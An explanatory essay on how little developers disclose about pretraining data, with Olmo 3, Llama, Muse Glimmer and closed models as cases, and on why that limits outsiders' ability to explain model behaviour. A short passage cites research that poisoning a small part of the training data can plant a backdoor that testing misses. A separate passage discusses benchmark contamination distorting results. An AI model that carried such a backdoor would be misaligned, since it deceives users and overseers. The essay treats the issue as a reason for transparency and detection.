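# Undisclosed pretraining data in open-weight and closed AI models, and what it prevents outsiders from explaining

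## What pretraining data is, and what it could explain

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It computes these probabilities using billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training the model on text. Most of the training happens in a first stage, pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, called the corpus. Later, much smaller stages turn the model into an assistant that answers questions.

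Most developers do not publish their pretraining data, including many that let anyone download the finished model. An outsider trying to explain why such a model gives a certain answer, or to judge someone else's explanation, can examine the model but not its pretraining data. How serious that is depends on what needs explaining. A model whose developer published everything is a useful first case.

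### From web pages to an assistant

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, released Olmo 3 in 2025 in two sizes, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3* how they built the models. They started with 104 snapshots, up to the end of 2024, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages saved by an automated crawler. Extracting the readable text gave them 252.6 billion documents. They used simple rules to remove spam and adult sites, pages that were very short or very long, and pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and a classifier to remove pages that were not in English. This left 38.8 billion documents, about 15 per cent of the total.

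Three quarters of those were copies. The team removed exact duplicates, then near-duplicates (such as the same article under a different site header), then long strings that recurred in otherwise different pages. Deduplication left 9.7 billion documents.

Next came the data mixture, meaning the sources in the corpus and the share of training each one makes up. The team sorted the web pages into 24 topics and scored each page for quality with another classifier, whose examples of good text included chatbot conversations and answers from a question forum. They trained many tiny models, each on a different blend, used the results to predict how any blend would perform on a set of tests, and picked the one with the best prediction. Within a topic, the highest-rated pages could appear up to seven times while the lowest-rated dropped out. With other sources added, the result looked like this:

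| Source | Tokens collected | Tokens used in pretraining | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Common Crawl) | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% |
| Research papers in LaTeX | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% |
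| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |
| Total | 9.31 trillion | 5.93 trillion | 100% |

Training repeated the code data about three times on average and used no more than about one in eighty of the original web documents. Nobody could infer these figures from the raw data alone.

During pretraining, the model processes the 5.93 trillion tokens in batches, and after each batch the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct next token slightly more probable. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) estimates the size of the text at 23.7 terabytes, at four bytes per token.

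The next stage is midtraining, which is shorter and uses selected, higher-quality text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition. The stage usually favours code, mathematics and text in the form of instructions. Olmo 3 was midtrained on 100 billion tokens. More than half of these were synthetic, and much of the synthetic text was question-and-answer pairs, worked mathematics and reasoning traces from other models. A model can therefore be trained on a good deal of assistant-like text before assistant training begins, and an outsider who knows only the post-training data will miss it. Olmo 3 was also trained on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the size of the model, to handle long documents.

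In post-training, the last stage, developers fine-tune the model on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* counts 45 billion tokens for post-training, so pretraining supplies about 97 per cent of the tokens that went into the 7-billion-parameter model. The proportions vary between models. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists Nemotron-4 with 8 trillion tokens of general pretraining and 1 trillion of midtraining. Token counts don't measure influence, since post-training uses few tokens but makes the model answer a question instead of merely continuing it.

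### What developers release

Olmo 3 is a fully open model, which means its developer released the weights, the training code and the training data. Some developers of fully open models release the means to rebuild the data instead. Developers of open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Google's Gemma 3, release only the weights. Anyone can download, run and examine these models, but can't see the data they were trained on. Users can access a closed model only through the developer's service, where they see its answers but not its weights.

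Few models are fully open, and researchers seek them out. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes models, included Olmo and the Swiss model Apertus because their data are known and their developers had released checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

A developer can release a model's weights without disclosing much about its pretraining data. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for pretraining disclosure. The 27 open-weight releases met an average of 5.19 criteria, and the 14 fully open releases met an average of 16.07. They note that part of the gap is built into the method, because releasing the data helps a model qualify as fully open and also raises its score. Of the open-weight releases, 23 stated the size of the corpus, but none adequately described the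 subjects or domains it covered.

Developers can disclose pretraining data at three levels of detail. The most detailed is the corpus itself, which lets anyone search for a sentence and count the copies. The next is the recipe, meaning the sources, their shares, the filters and perhaps the code. With a recipe, an outsider can build something similar and see what the developer was aiming for, but cannot tell whether a particular page survived the filters. The least detailed is a prose summary, such as a statement that the developer used public web pages, code and some licensed material. The public summary that the EU AI Act requires from providers of general-purpose models is also at this level. Islam and Zaman observe that readers learn little even from the name Common Crawl if they do not know which pages the developer kept.

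An outsider can work out the mixture from the corpus and write the summary from the mixture, but cannot go the other way. That is why it matters less than it might seem that only three of the 14 fully open releases properly documented their domains. The data are there to count. (Even Olmo 3's published mixture is, strictly, a reconstruction of what the training run sampled.)

People disagree about whether a developer may call a model "open source" while withholding its training data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, issued a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires the code, the parameters and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not the dataset itself. The Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives partly legal reasons for this, since a hospital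 cannot hand out patient records and a rule demanding all data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche. The Initiative also argues that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from its training data, so the data is not "source code" in the usual sense.

In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects this. He argues that training data is a neural network's source code because it is how the model gets programmed, and he would call models without it "open weights". Stefano Maffulli, the Initiative's director, replied under the post that developers must release all the data they can legally share. The Initiative's answers include that duty, but the text of the definition requires only a full description of the data and a list of where to get the available parts.

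The definition is less lax than its critics suggest, since the volunteers who tested it passed Olmo and failed Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral. Some members of Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used free operating system, wanted a stricter rule. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) would have denied free-software status to any model released without its original training data, but its proposer withdrew it. Knowing whether a model meets the Initiative's definition does little to explain its behaviour, because a developer can meet the definition and still lawfully withhold the documents that produced that behaviour.

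### How a model works, and how it came to work that way

Suppose an assistant repeatedly and falsely tells users that people from one small immigrant community pay no income tax. A researcher with the weights can use mechanistic interpretability to look for the cause inside the model. She might find a feature, a pattern of internal activity, that responds to the community's name and raises the probability of words about tax evasion. If she suppresses the feature and the claim disappears, she has explained at least part of why the assistant makes it. Philosophers of science call this "explaining why by explaining how", a phrase that *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts for the field.

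She still does not know why the model has that feature. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) borrows Niko Tinbergen's distinction between the mechanism behind an animal's behaviour and how that behaviour developed. For a model, development means its training data and methods. Interpretability has mostly studied mechanism, and *Position* (2026) argues that it neglects the "ultimate cause" of the structures it finds. That cause lies in the model's training history.

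There is still a good argument that the weights are enough without the pretraining data. The corpus affects what a model does only through the weights. If the text were deleted after training, the model would give exactly the same answers, so whoever has the weights has everything the model itself contributes to an answer. The weights are also the place to intervene. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) counts this as a strength of mechanistic explanation, because a researcher who alters the parts of a mechanism one at a time learns what each contributes and gains some control over the outcome. Behavioural tests would cover the rest, because what matters to users is whether the assistant repeats the slander, and a tester can count how often it does. And no one could read 24 terabytes of text even if it were disclosed.

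This argument seems right about prediction and control, but it doesn't answer questions about origin, some of which are very practical. These include whether the claim came from one hoax that a better filter would have caught or from thousands of ordinary pages, whether the developer's next model will learn it from the same corpus, and whether somebody planted it. Quite different texts could produce much the same association, and then the feature alone would not be enough to tell them apart.

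*Re: Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025), a post to a Debian mailing list, cites research in which control over a small portion of the training data was enough to implant a back door, a hidden response to particular prompts. The post says that finding a back door is never easy, but that the data makes it possible, and that without the data it becomes a far harder reverse-engineering problem. This is an argument by analogy with ordinary software, not a measurement. Still, testing alone can miss a back door because testers can only try the prompts they think of.

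How to interpret a behavioural test depends on the model's training data. Ettinger and colleagues describe a case from research on reinforcement learning, much of which uses open-weight models with undisclosed pretraining and midtraining data. If the midtraining data included the benchmark, the model can improve as much from spurious rewards as from correct ones. A researcher who sees only the scores would wrongly attribute the gain to the training method.

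Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, goes further and doubts that anyone can read even the mechanism correctly from the finished model. She told Quanta Magazine (2025) that structures that look important may be vestigial, left over from early in training and no longer used. *Position* gives the example of selectivity, a unit's tendency to respond to one kind of input, which proved to be a side effect of training and a poor guide to how capable models work. This objection is a weaker argument for open data than it seems, because a researcher can often expose a vestigial structure by disabling it in the finished model and seeing that nothing changes. Much of what Saphra asks for is also checkpoints, which a developer could release without releasing any of the corpus. Checkpoints would show when the association with tax evasion formed, but researchers would still need the data to find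 out which text formed it.

### Four questions about origin

"Where did this come from?" is really four questions:

1. Which sources went into the corpus, and in what shares?
2. Did the corpus contain this document or benchmark, and how many times?
3. Which documents contributed to this behaviour?
4. What would the model do had they been absent?

For the claim about tax, the researcher could use the sources and their shares to learn how much of the corpus came from political forums, for example, and whether the community's own writing got through the filters. A good recipe would provide much of this information. The filters are a real concern because Islam and Zaman cite an earlier audit of C4, a cleaned-up web corpus, which found that its filters had disproportionately removed text associated with minorities.

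Now suppose she suspects one old newspaper article, long since retracted, that hundreds of sites copied. The recipe is not enough to work out how often the model was trained on it. Deduplication may have cut the hundreds of copies to one, and repetition of highly rated pages may have turned that one into seven, so the number of copies on the web is a poor guide. Her tests may also have been in the corpus. If it included a benchmark for prejudice with its answers, the assistant might pass that benchmark and still slander people in conversation.

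Finding the article in the corpus would not prove that the model got the claim from it. The model may have picked up the claim from scattered remarks that never state it outright, or carried it over from text about some other group. Methods that score how much each training document contributed to an output are meant to distinguish these possibilities, but they can't be used without access to the documents.

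Removing an article that contributed to a model's claim may make no difference, because a thousand forum posts might teach the model the same thing. A researcher can test this directly by retraining the model without the suspect text and checking whether it still makes the claim. Ettinger and colleagues report that training their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors and cost about $2.75 million. The researcher would have to pay most of that again for each set of documents she wanted to rule out.

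## What Meta and other open-weight developers have disclosed

An outsider can start with what the developer has published, usually a technical report and a model card, which is a shorter description on the download page. Meta released Llama 1, the first of its Llama family, to researchers in February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) names every source in the training corpus and gives its share. All of the data was publicly available. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues also complained that most existing models relied on private or undocumented data, and gave "Social media conversations" as an example of how such data was labeled.

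### Llama 1

| Source | Share of training | Tokens processed | Passes over the source | Size on disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Common Crawl) | 67.0% | 938 billion | 1.10 | 3.3 TB |
| C4 | 15.0% | 210 billion | 1.06 | 783 GB |
| Code from GitHub | 4.5% | 63 billion | 0.64 | 328 GB |
| Wikipedia, in 20 languages | 4.5% | 63 billion | 2.45 | 83 GB |
| Books (Project Gutenberg and Books3) | 4.5% | 63 billion | 2.23 | 85 GB |
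| Research papers from arXiv | 2.5% | 35 billion | 1.06 | 92 GB |
| Stack Exchange | 2.0% | 28 billion | 1.03 | 78 GB |

The token counts are the shares multiplied by 1.4 trillion, the total for the two larger models.

Suppose the assistant that slanders an immigrant community over tax had been built on Llama 1. The researcher would know from this table that 82 per cent of the training text came from web pages, including the 15 per cent that came from C4, the web corpus whose filters had disproportionately removed text associated with minorities. Because Meta named C4, she could apply other people's findings about C4 to Llama.

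The number of passes over each source matters to anyone checking whether a model was trained on a particular document. Training went over the Wikipedia text about two and a half times but left more than a third of the collected code unused. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models processed only 1 trillion tokens, in the same proportions, or about 0.8 passes over the Common Crawl pages. So roughly a fifth of those pages were in the corpus but were not used to train the smaller models.

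Knowing how much of each source went into Llama's training data also made it possible to propose explanations for its results. Llama's largest model did slightly worse than two rivals, Chinchilla and PaLM, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. Touvron and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a shortage of books and academic papers, since Llama had 177 gigabytes of them and the rivals had up to 2 terabytes of books. Testing this hypothesis would require training another model on more books.

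The report is much less useful for determining whether the corpus included a particular web page. It gives the years of the five Common Crawl snapshots (2017 to 2020) but doesn't identify them. It also describes a classifier that kept pages resembling those used as references in Wikipedia, but doesn't give the score a page needed to be kept. *RedPajama* (2024) describes an attempt by outsiders to recreate the corpus from the report. They dropped web pages that scored below 0.25, which left about as much text as Meta had, but two corpora of the same size can contain different pages. *Dolma* (2024), the paper on an earlier open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, notes the smaller omission that Meta reported no separate language identification for the code, books, research papers or Stack Exchange text.

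Outsiders could learn more about the remaining third of the training text because its sources, including C4, Books3 and the Wikipedia dumps, were public at the time. They could search these sources for a sentence or a title and usually tell correctly whether it was in the training text.

### From Llama 2 to Llama 4

Llama 2 followed in July 2023. Meta's report describes a new mix of 2 trillion tokens of publicly available data, with nothing from Meta's own products or services. Meta removed certain sites known to hold a lot of personal information and gave extra weight to the most factual sources, but did not name the sites or the sources. The report does break the corpus down by language, and almost 90 per cent of it is English.

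In their audit of model documentation, Islam and Zaman give Llama 2 a score of 6 out of 24, down from 10 for Llama 1. If the researcher took Meta's word, she could rule out a private feed of Facebook posts as the source of the tax claim with Llama 2. She could not tell what share of the corpus came from forums or news sites, and she had no list of public datasets to search for the retracted article.

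Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July, with a much longer report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The corpus had grown to about 15.6 trillion tokens, of which roughly 50 per cent was general knowledge, 25 per cent mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent code and 8 per cent multilingual text. The report describes the cleaning in some detail. Meta dropped domains with adult content or a lot of personal information, removed duplicate web addresses, documents and lines, and filtered the rest with classifiers and simple rules. For one classifier, Meta used Llama 2 to label sample pages by whether they met a written standard of quality, then trained a smaller model to predict those labels.

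If Llama 2 undervalued the immigrant community's own newspapers, the filter would have removed them from Llama 3.1's corpus, and people outside the community would have written most of the remaining text about it. The researcher could test how Llama 2 rates some of those newspapers. She still couldn't establish what the corpus contained, because "general knowledge" describes subject matter and could cover an encyclopaedia, a newspaper archive or a message board.

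The audit's scores for the three releases show the same trade-off. Llama scored 3, then 0, then 3 on Islam and Zaman's three indicators for how a developer processed its data, and 2, then 1, then 0 on their seven indicators for how the developer acquired it. Llama 3.1's total of 8 is therefore higher than Llama 2's, although its documents contain less about where the text came from.

One of the credits lost between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 concerned data from the developer's own products. Llama 2 presumably earned that credit because Meta said it had used no such data. Llama 4's model card, from April 2025, lists publicly available data, licensed data and information from Meta's products and services, including public posts on Instagram and Facebook and people's conversations with Meta AI, the company's assistant. It gives totals of about 40 trillion tokens for the smaller model, Scout, and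 22 trillion for Maverick, but doesn't break them down by source.

A false claim about taxes in Llama 4's output might come from Facebook posts, but the card doesn't give enough information to judge how likely that is. With Llama 1, a researcher could have searched a public copy of some of the sources. Nobody outside Meta has a copy of the posts as Meta collected and filtered them, or of the conversations. Llama 4 is missing from the audit, which normally required a technical report, so the scores of 10, 6 and 8 end on a partial recovery. Llama 4's card alone would probably have scored lower.

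### What Kadrey v. Meta brought out

Court papers have revealed some of what the later reports omit. In July 2023 the novelist Richard Kadrey and two other authors sued Meta in a federal court in California for copying their books. They relied on the Llama 1 report, which named Books3 as a source. Books3 was a public dataset of nearly 200,000 books taken from a pirate site, and the plaintiffs could check it for their titles.

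The case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, then revealed facts that no Llama report contains. Meta had downloaded books from Library Genesis, or LibGen, a very large pirate library, and later from Anna's Archive, a site that combines several such libraries. An internal document unsealed in January 2025 recorded that Meta's AI team had approval to use LibGen for Llama 3 after the question went to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. The plaintiffs' lawyers said Meta downloaded at least 81.7 terabytes through Anna's Archive. That is far more than the 85 gigabytes of books listed in Llama 1's table, though the figures are not directly comparable because scanned books take up much more space than their text.

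In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that, on the evidence the plaintiffs had presented, training on their books was fair use. The ruling settled that question between these parties, and the facts about the training data remain in the court record.

Meta described Llama 3's pretraining data as coming from publicly available sources, which was true in the sense that anyone could download LibGen. A reader of the published shares would not have guessed that "general knowledge" might include the full text of copyrighted novels, and might have attributed Llama 3.1's ability to continue a novel at length to fan sites and quotations on the web. The court record makes training on whole books a much better explanation, which is consistent with other work that found the model had memorised long passages of some books.

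Even so, the record is a poor substitute for the corpus. A download shows that Meta had a book, and the approval shows that Meta meant to train on the collection. Neither shows whether a given book was still there after deduplication and filtering, or how many times Meta trained on it.

Meta stopped naming sources with the Llama 2 report, which came out less than two weeks after the authors used the Llama 1 table in their complaint against the company. That timing makes it doubtful that the complaint prompted the change, though Meta's lawyers may have anticipated the risk. Meta knew about the lawsuit when it published later reports. Whatever the reason for the change, naming a source now gives potential plaintiffs something to search for that the phrase "publicly available data" does not.

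### Muse Glimmer and its teacher

In August 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for running agents (programs that carry out tasks using other software) on a personal computer. The model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, describes the training data in one sentence. That sentence lists publicly available data, third-party data and information from Meta's products and services, which outside vendors and Meta's staff had "curated and enriched". The technical report, *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), came out in October. Its pretraining section lists web documents, code, mathematics, multilingual text and images, with a cut-off date of 4 January 2026, but does not give the sources, the proportion of each type or the total size.

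The same section gives the makeup of the text that Meta used to build the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens: 35 per cent code, 35 per cent multilingual text, 15 per cent mathematics and 15 per cent English. Glimmer took its tokenizer from Llama 4, and the data mixture used to train Glimmer itself could be quite different.

Readers can estimate the size of Glimmer's training run from a planning figure Meta used when choosing between designs. Meta planned for 550 tokens per parameter in designs of the kind it eventually chose. For Glimmer, that comes to between 14 and 16 trillion tokens, depending on which parameters Meta counted. The actual total may differ from the plan.

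Glimmer is also harder to explain than a Llama model because Meta trained it by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns from the token that comes next in the text. While Meta was pretraining its larger model, Muse Spark, it recorded the scores Spark gave to its 256 top candidates for each next token. Glimmer learned to match the probabilities derived from those scores for the first 95 per cent of its pretraining, and learned from the actual next tokens only in the last 5 per cent.

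The source of a distilled model's behaviour may be in data that only its teacher processed. Suppose Spark had picked up the false claim about tax from an article in a part of its corpus that Glimmer never processed. Spark might then have given slightly too much probability to words about tax evasion whenever the community's name came up, even on a page about cookery, and Glimmer would have learned from those probabilities. A researcher could search every document that Glimmer processed and not find the article. How often this happens is an empirical question, but because it can happen, a full answer about Glimmer's data also requires Spark's.

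Meta has described the two data mixes only as similar, in a statement quoted by IT-Online. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which EU law requires, gives the amount of each type of data used to train Spark as a range. Outsiders can at least examine a relative of the teacher, an 816-billion-parameter model that Meta released on 15 October and announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

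The later training stages added more text that nobody outside Meta has seen. Glimmer's midtraining included synthetic reasoning traces and, in a second phase, records of agents using tools. In post-training, Meta fine-tuned Glimmer partly on Spark's successful attempts at tasks, after removing those that revealed which model had produced them. This was a sensible precaution against Glimmer identifying itself as Spark, but it also removed the most obvious clue to which of Glimmer's behaviors came from Spark.

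*Muse Glimmer 30B* states that Meta screened every benchmark in its main comparison for contamination, meaning the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. Without access to that data, outsiders have to accept this or look for indirect signs of contamination in the model's answers.

### Other open-weight developers

Meta's record is, if anything, better than average. Islam and Zaman took their 24 indicators from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they publish about their models. They kept only the indicators that bear on pretraining, such as whether a developer describes its data in enough detail for others to replicate it. Each release got one point for each indicator that its official documents satisfied. These are the scores of all 27 open-weight entries, in order of release:

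| Family | Developer | Scores out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (1, 2, 3.1) | Meta | 10, 6, 8 |
| Falcon (original, 2, Mamba, H1) | Technology Innovation Institute | 10, 4, 7, 6 |
| DeepSeek (LLM, MoE, V2, V3, V3.2, V4-Flash) | DeepSeek | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 |
| Qwen (1, 2, 2.5, 3) | Alibaba | 5, 3, 3, 5 |
| Gemma (1, 2, 3) | Google | 5, 5, 4 |
| Phi (1.5, 3, 4, 4-mini) | Microsoft | 5, 9, 7, 3 |
| Mistral (7B, Mixtral, Ministral 3) | Mistral AI | 1, 1, 3 |

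These scores average 5.19, compared with 16.07 for fully open models. The highest open-weight score is 10 and the lowest fully open score is 14, so the two groups do not overlap, though part of the gap comes from how Islam and Zaman defined the groups.

Changes within a family are more informative because they don't depend on the grouping. The seven families' first releases averaged 6.0 and their latest averaged 4.6. DeepSeek's scores fell most steadily. Across all families with more than one release, including the fully open ones, scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7.

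Some of that decline may come from the method. The audit scored the documents available in 2026, so older models had had more time to accumulate documentation. A developer that kept the same data practices but did not say so in its new report lost the points. The sample also covers only selected models, and the requirement for a technical report probably favours well-documented ones.

The coding is another weak point. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6, coded the documents first. One author then checked every decision, and the other checked the results with the earlier decisions in view. That should catch plain mistakes, but it doesn't measure how far two people coding separately would have agreed. A one-point drop like Gemma's therefore tells us little, though DeepSeek's three successive drops are harder to dismiss.

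The individual indicators matter more than the totals for explaining a particular behaviour. Developers adequately described how they acquired their data for five of the 27 open-weight entries and identified their main public datasets for one. No entry's data was described well enough for others to replicate it. The developers do publish how many tokens they trained on. Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen 3, DeepSeek 14.8 trillion for V3 and Google 14 trillion for the largest Gemma 3. A researcher can tell from these figures that Qwen 3 processed more than twice as much text as DeepSeek-V3, but not whether the extra text was news, code or synthetic exercises.

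Gemma 3 also has the same problem as Glimmer, since Google trained it by distillation from a larger model.

NVIDIA discloses more than most developers of its size. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) divides the pretraining corpus into 19 categories and describes two phases of training, the first favouring variety and the second favouring quality. Filtered and synthetic web text made up about 49 per cent of the tokens in the first phase and 38 per cent in the second. The report also names some of the datasets, including FinePDFs, a public collection of text from PDF files. An outsider can search FinePDFs for the retracted article. If it is there, the model may have trained on it, though NVIDIA filtered the collection further before using it.

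Most of the models that people download are adaptations of somebody else's model, and it is often unclear whose. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Only 7.1 per cent listed any training datasets in their metadata, and 29.6 per cent listed the model they were based on. These figures exaggerate the practical problem, because most of the models are obscure (fewer than 8 per cent had received a "like") and a developer may describe the data in the text of the model card. Still, someone investigating an adapted model may have to identify the original before she can look for information about its pretraining data.

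### What fully open releases leave out

The Allen Institute lets outsiders download the mixed corpus for Olmo 3, search it for a retracted article, count the copies and read the code that set how often each page would appear. No open-weight release in the audit allows this. Apertus, the Swiss model, comes with scripts for rebuilding its corpus of about 15 trillion tokens. Its developers removed a site's pages from older snapshots if the site had since opted out of AI crawling.

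Yet Islam and Zaman found gaps in these releases as well. None of the 14 fully open entries adequately reported the languages in its corpus, while two open-weight entries did, including Llama 2. None of the 41 entries of either kind met the indicator for overlap between training data and test questions, which requires more than the overlap figures some developers had published for selected benchmarks. Olmo 3 scored 17, the same as Olmo 2. It gained credit for disclosures about crawling, domains and hardware, but lost credit on the computing power used, who provided it and which other models Olmo 3 depended on.

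Most of these gaps in the fully open releases are missing documentation, which a researcher can fill in by counting what is in the corpus. The audit applies its criteria so literally that no fully open release gets the point for giving third parties access to the data. When Gemma or DeepSeek scores low on the same indicators, researchers have no corpus to check, so they can't fill in the missing information.

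Public data can disappear, which is one of the gaps that counting cannot close. Cerebras-GPT, a 2023 family of models from the chip maker Cerebras, has the highest score in the audit, 18. Cerebras trained it on the Pile, the public collection that contained Books3. The site that hosted Books3 took it down in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group, so researchers can no longer get the complete corpus from its original source. Apertus's scripts also work only as long as the datasets they draw on stay online.

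Synthetic text makes a model's habits harder to trace. Olmo 3's midtraining data included reasoning traces that other models wrote. A researcher can find and read the traces that taught Olmo a habit. But if an open-weight model wrote them, she can't search that model's pretraining data for the source of the habit, because the data is not available.

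## What is known about the data of closed models

Outsiders cannot download a closed model's weights, so most of what they know about its training data comes from the developer. OpenAI used to disclose a good deal. A table in its 2020 paper on GPT-3 lists five sources: filtered pages from Common Crawl (60 per cent of training), web pages that Reddit users had linked to (22 per cent), two collections called Books1 and Books2 (8 per cent each), and Wikipedia (3 per cent). OpenAI didn't explain where the books came from.

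In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that it had pretrained the model on publicly available data and data licensed from other companies. It did not disclose how it built the dataset, the model's size or the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. Four months later, Meta stopped naming the sources of its pretraining data.

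### System cards and model cards

Closed developers now describe their data mainly in the system cards or model cards they publish when they release a model. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), by the think tank Open Future, reprints several of these passages. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 (August 2025) describes the training data in one sentence, as "diverse datasets, including information that is publicly available on the internet", together with information from partners, users, trainers and researchers. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) lists public datasets, crawled pages, licensed data, data from users of Google's products, synthetic data, and data from Google's own business and staff.

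The other two developers, Anthropic and xAI, gave similar descriptions that year. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 lists "a proprietary mix of publicly available information on the Internet", data from third parties and contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data that Anthropic generated itself. xAI's card for Grok 4 lists public internet data, third-party data, data from users or contractors, and internally generated data.

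Suppose Grok repeated the false claim that immigrants pay no income tax, and Claude did not. The two models' cards name almost the same kinds of source and give no amounts, so a researcher could not use them to explain the difference. She could not rule out much either, because all four developers include data from users, and Meta's use of LibGen shows how much "publicly available" can cover.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

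*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from which Islam and Zaman took their indicators, scores 13 companies out of 100, with one point for each indicator. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last place at 14.

Training data was among the worst areas. Twenty of the indicators concern it, with 12 on how the company acquired its data, 3 on how it processed the data and 5 on what the data contains. The acquisition indicators cover, for example, the five largest sources of each type of data, such as licensed or synthetic data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies tended to do poorly on acquisition and content. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped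 with the tests it reported.

The fall of 17 points exaggerates how much companies' behaviour changed. The team rewrote the indicators for 2025, making several stricter, and added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without those four the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop. Companies also cooperated less, with only 30 per cent of those the team contacted agreeing to submit a report, compared with 74 per cent the year before. The team had to compile Anthropic's information itself. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, but the total alone isn't enough to tell how much of that was due to stricter marking and how much to reduced disclosure.

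The finding about data doesn't depend on that comparison, because companies also scored poorly on data in 2023 and 2024, under the old indicators. At the end of October 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) still cited the December 2025 edition.

### What EU law requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training. Providers must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The duty also applies to open-weight and fully open models.

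In the template, the provider first gives the size of the training data by ticking one of three bands for each medium. For text, the bands are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Olmo 3, with 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens, would be in the same band as a model trained on 2 billion. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 would both be in the top band, although Qwen 3 was trained on more than twice as much text.

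Next come the sources, and the detail required depends on the type:

- **Public datasets.** The provider must name and link to any dataset that makes up more than 3 per cent of its public data in a given medium, and describe the rest in general terms.
- **Licensed data.** It need only state whether it has licences and for which media.
- **Other private data.** It must list datasets whose use is already publicly known and describe the others generally.
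- **Crawled pages.** It must name its crawlers, give the dates of collection and list the top 10 per cent of domain names by the amount of content taken. Small companies may list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.
- **User data.** It must state whether it used people's interactions with its models or other products, and describe those products.
- **Synthetic data.** It must name the general-purpose models that produced it if they are on the market, and give some information about any others.

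A last part covers how the provider respected opt-outs from text mining and removed illegal content.

The list of domains would be the most valuable item for the researcher. If a forum notorious for hostility to the community were near the top, she would have a lead to follow. But even as specified, the list has a large gap, because it covers only pages that the provider crawled or had someone crawl for it. Sites in Common Crawl need not appear, since Common Crawl counts as a public dataset.

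The Commission also described the requirement in two ways. Its notice refers to a summary of the top domains "in a summarised narrative form", while the template specifies a list in the format "example.com". The Commission's *General FAQ* also calls it a list. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the rule's scope. A provider that wanted to name no domains could cite the looser wording, though the template's instruction seems hard to avoid.

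In its notice, the Commission deliberately exempts providers from disclosing the "exact mix and composition of data sources", citing trade secrets as a reason for limiting detail. The summary also covers all training stages together, from pretraining to post-training, so a provider can fill in every field correctly without revealing which sources it used at which stage.

The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models. Providers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and may leave gaps if they explain why they cannot fill them. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the duty, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

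### What developers have filed

During the first year, most large developers ignored the template. Open Future complained in December 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models with only the usual short descriptions. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that they had found only five summaries to assess, none from a leading closed developer. Small teams had managed to produce summaries, including the developers of Apertus, who earned straight A's.

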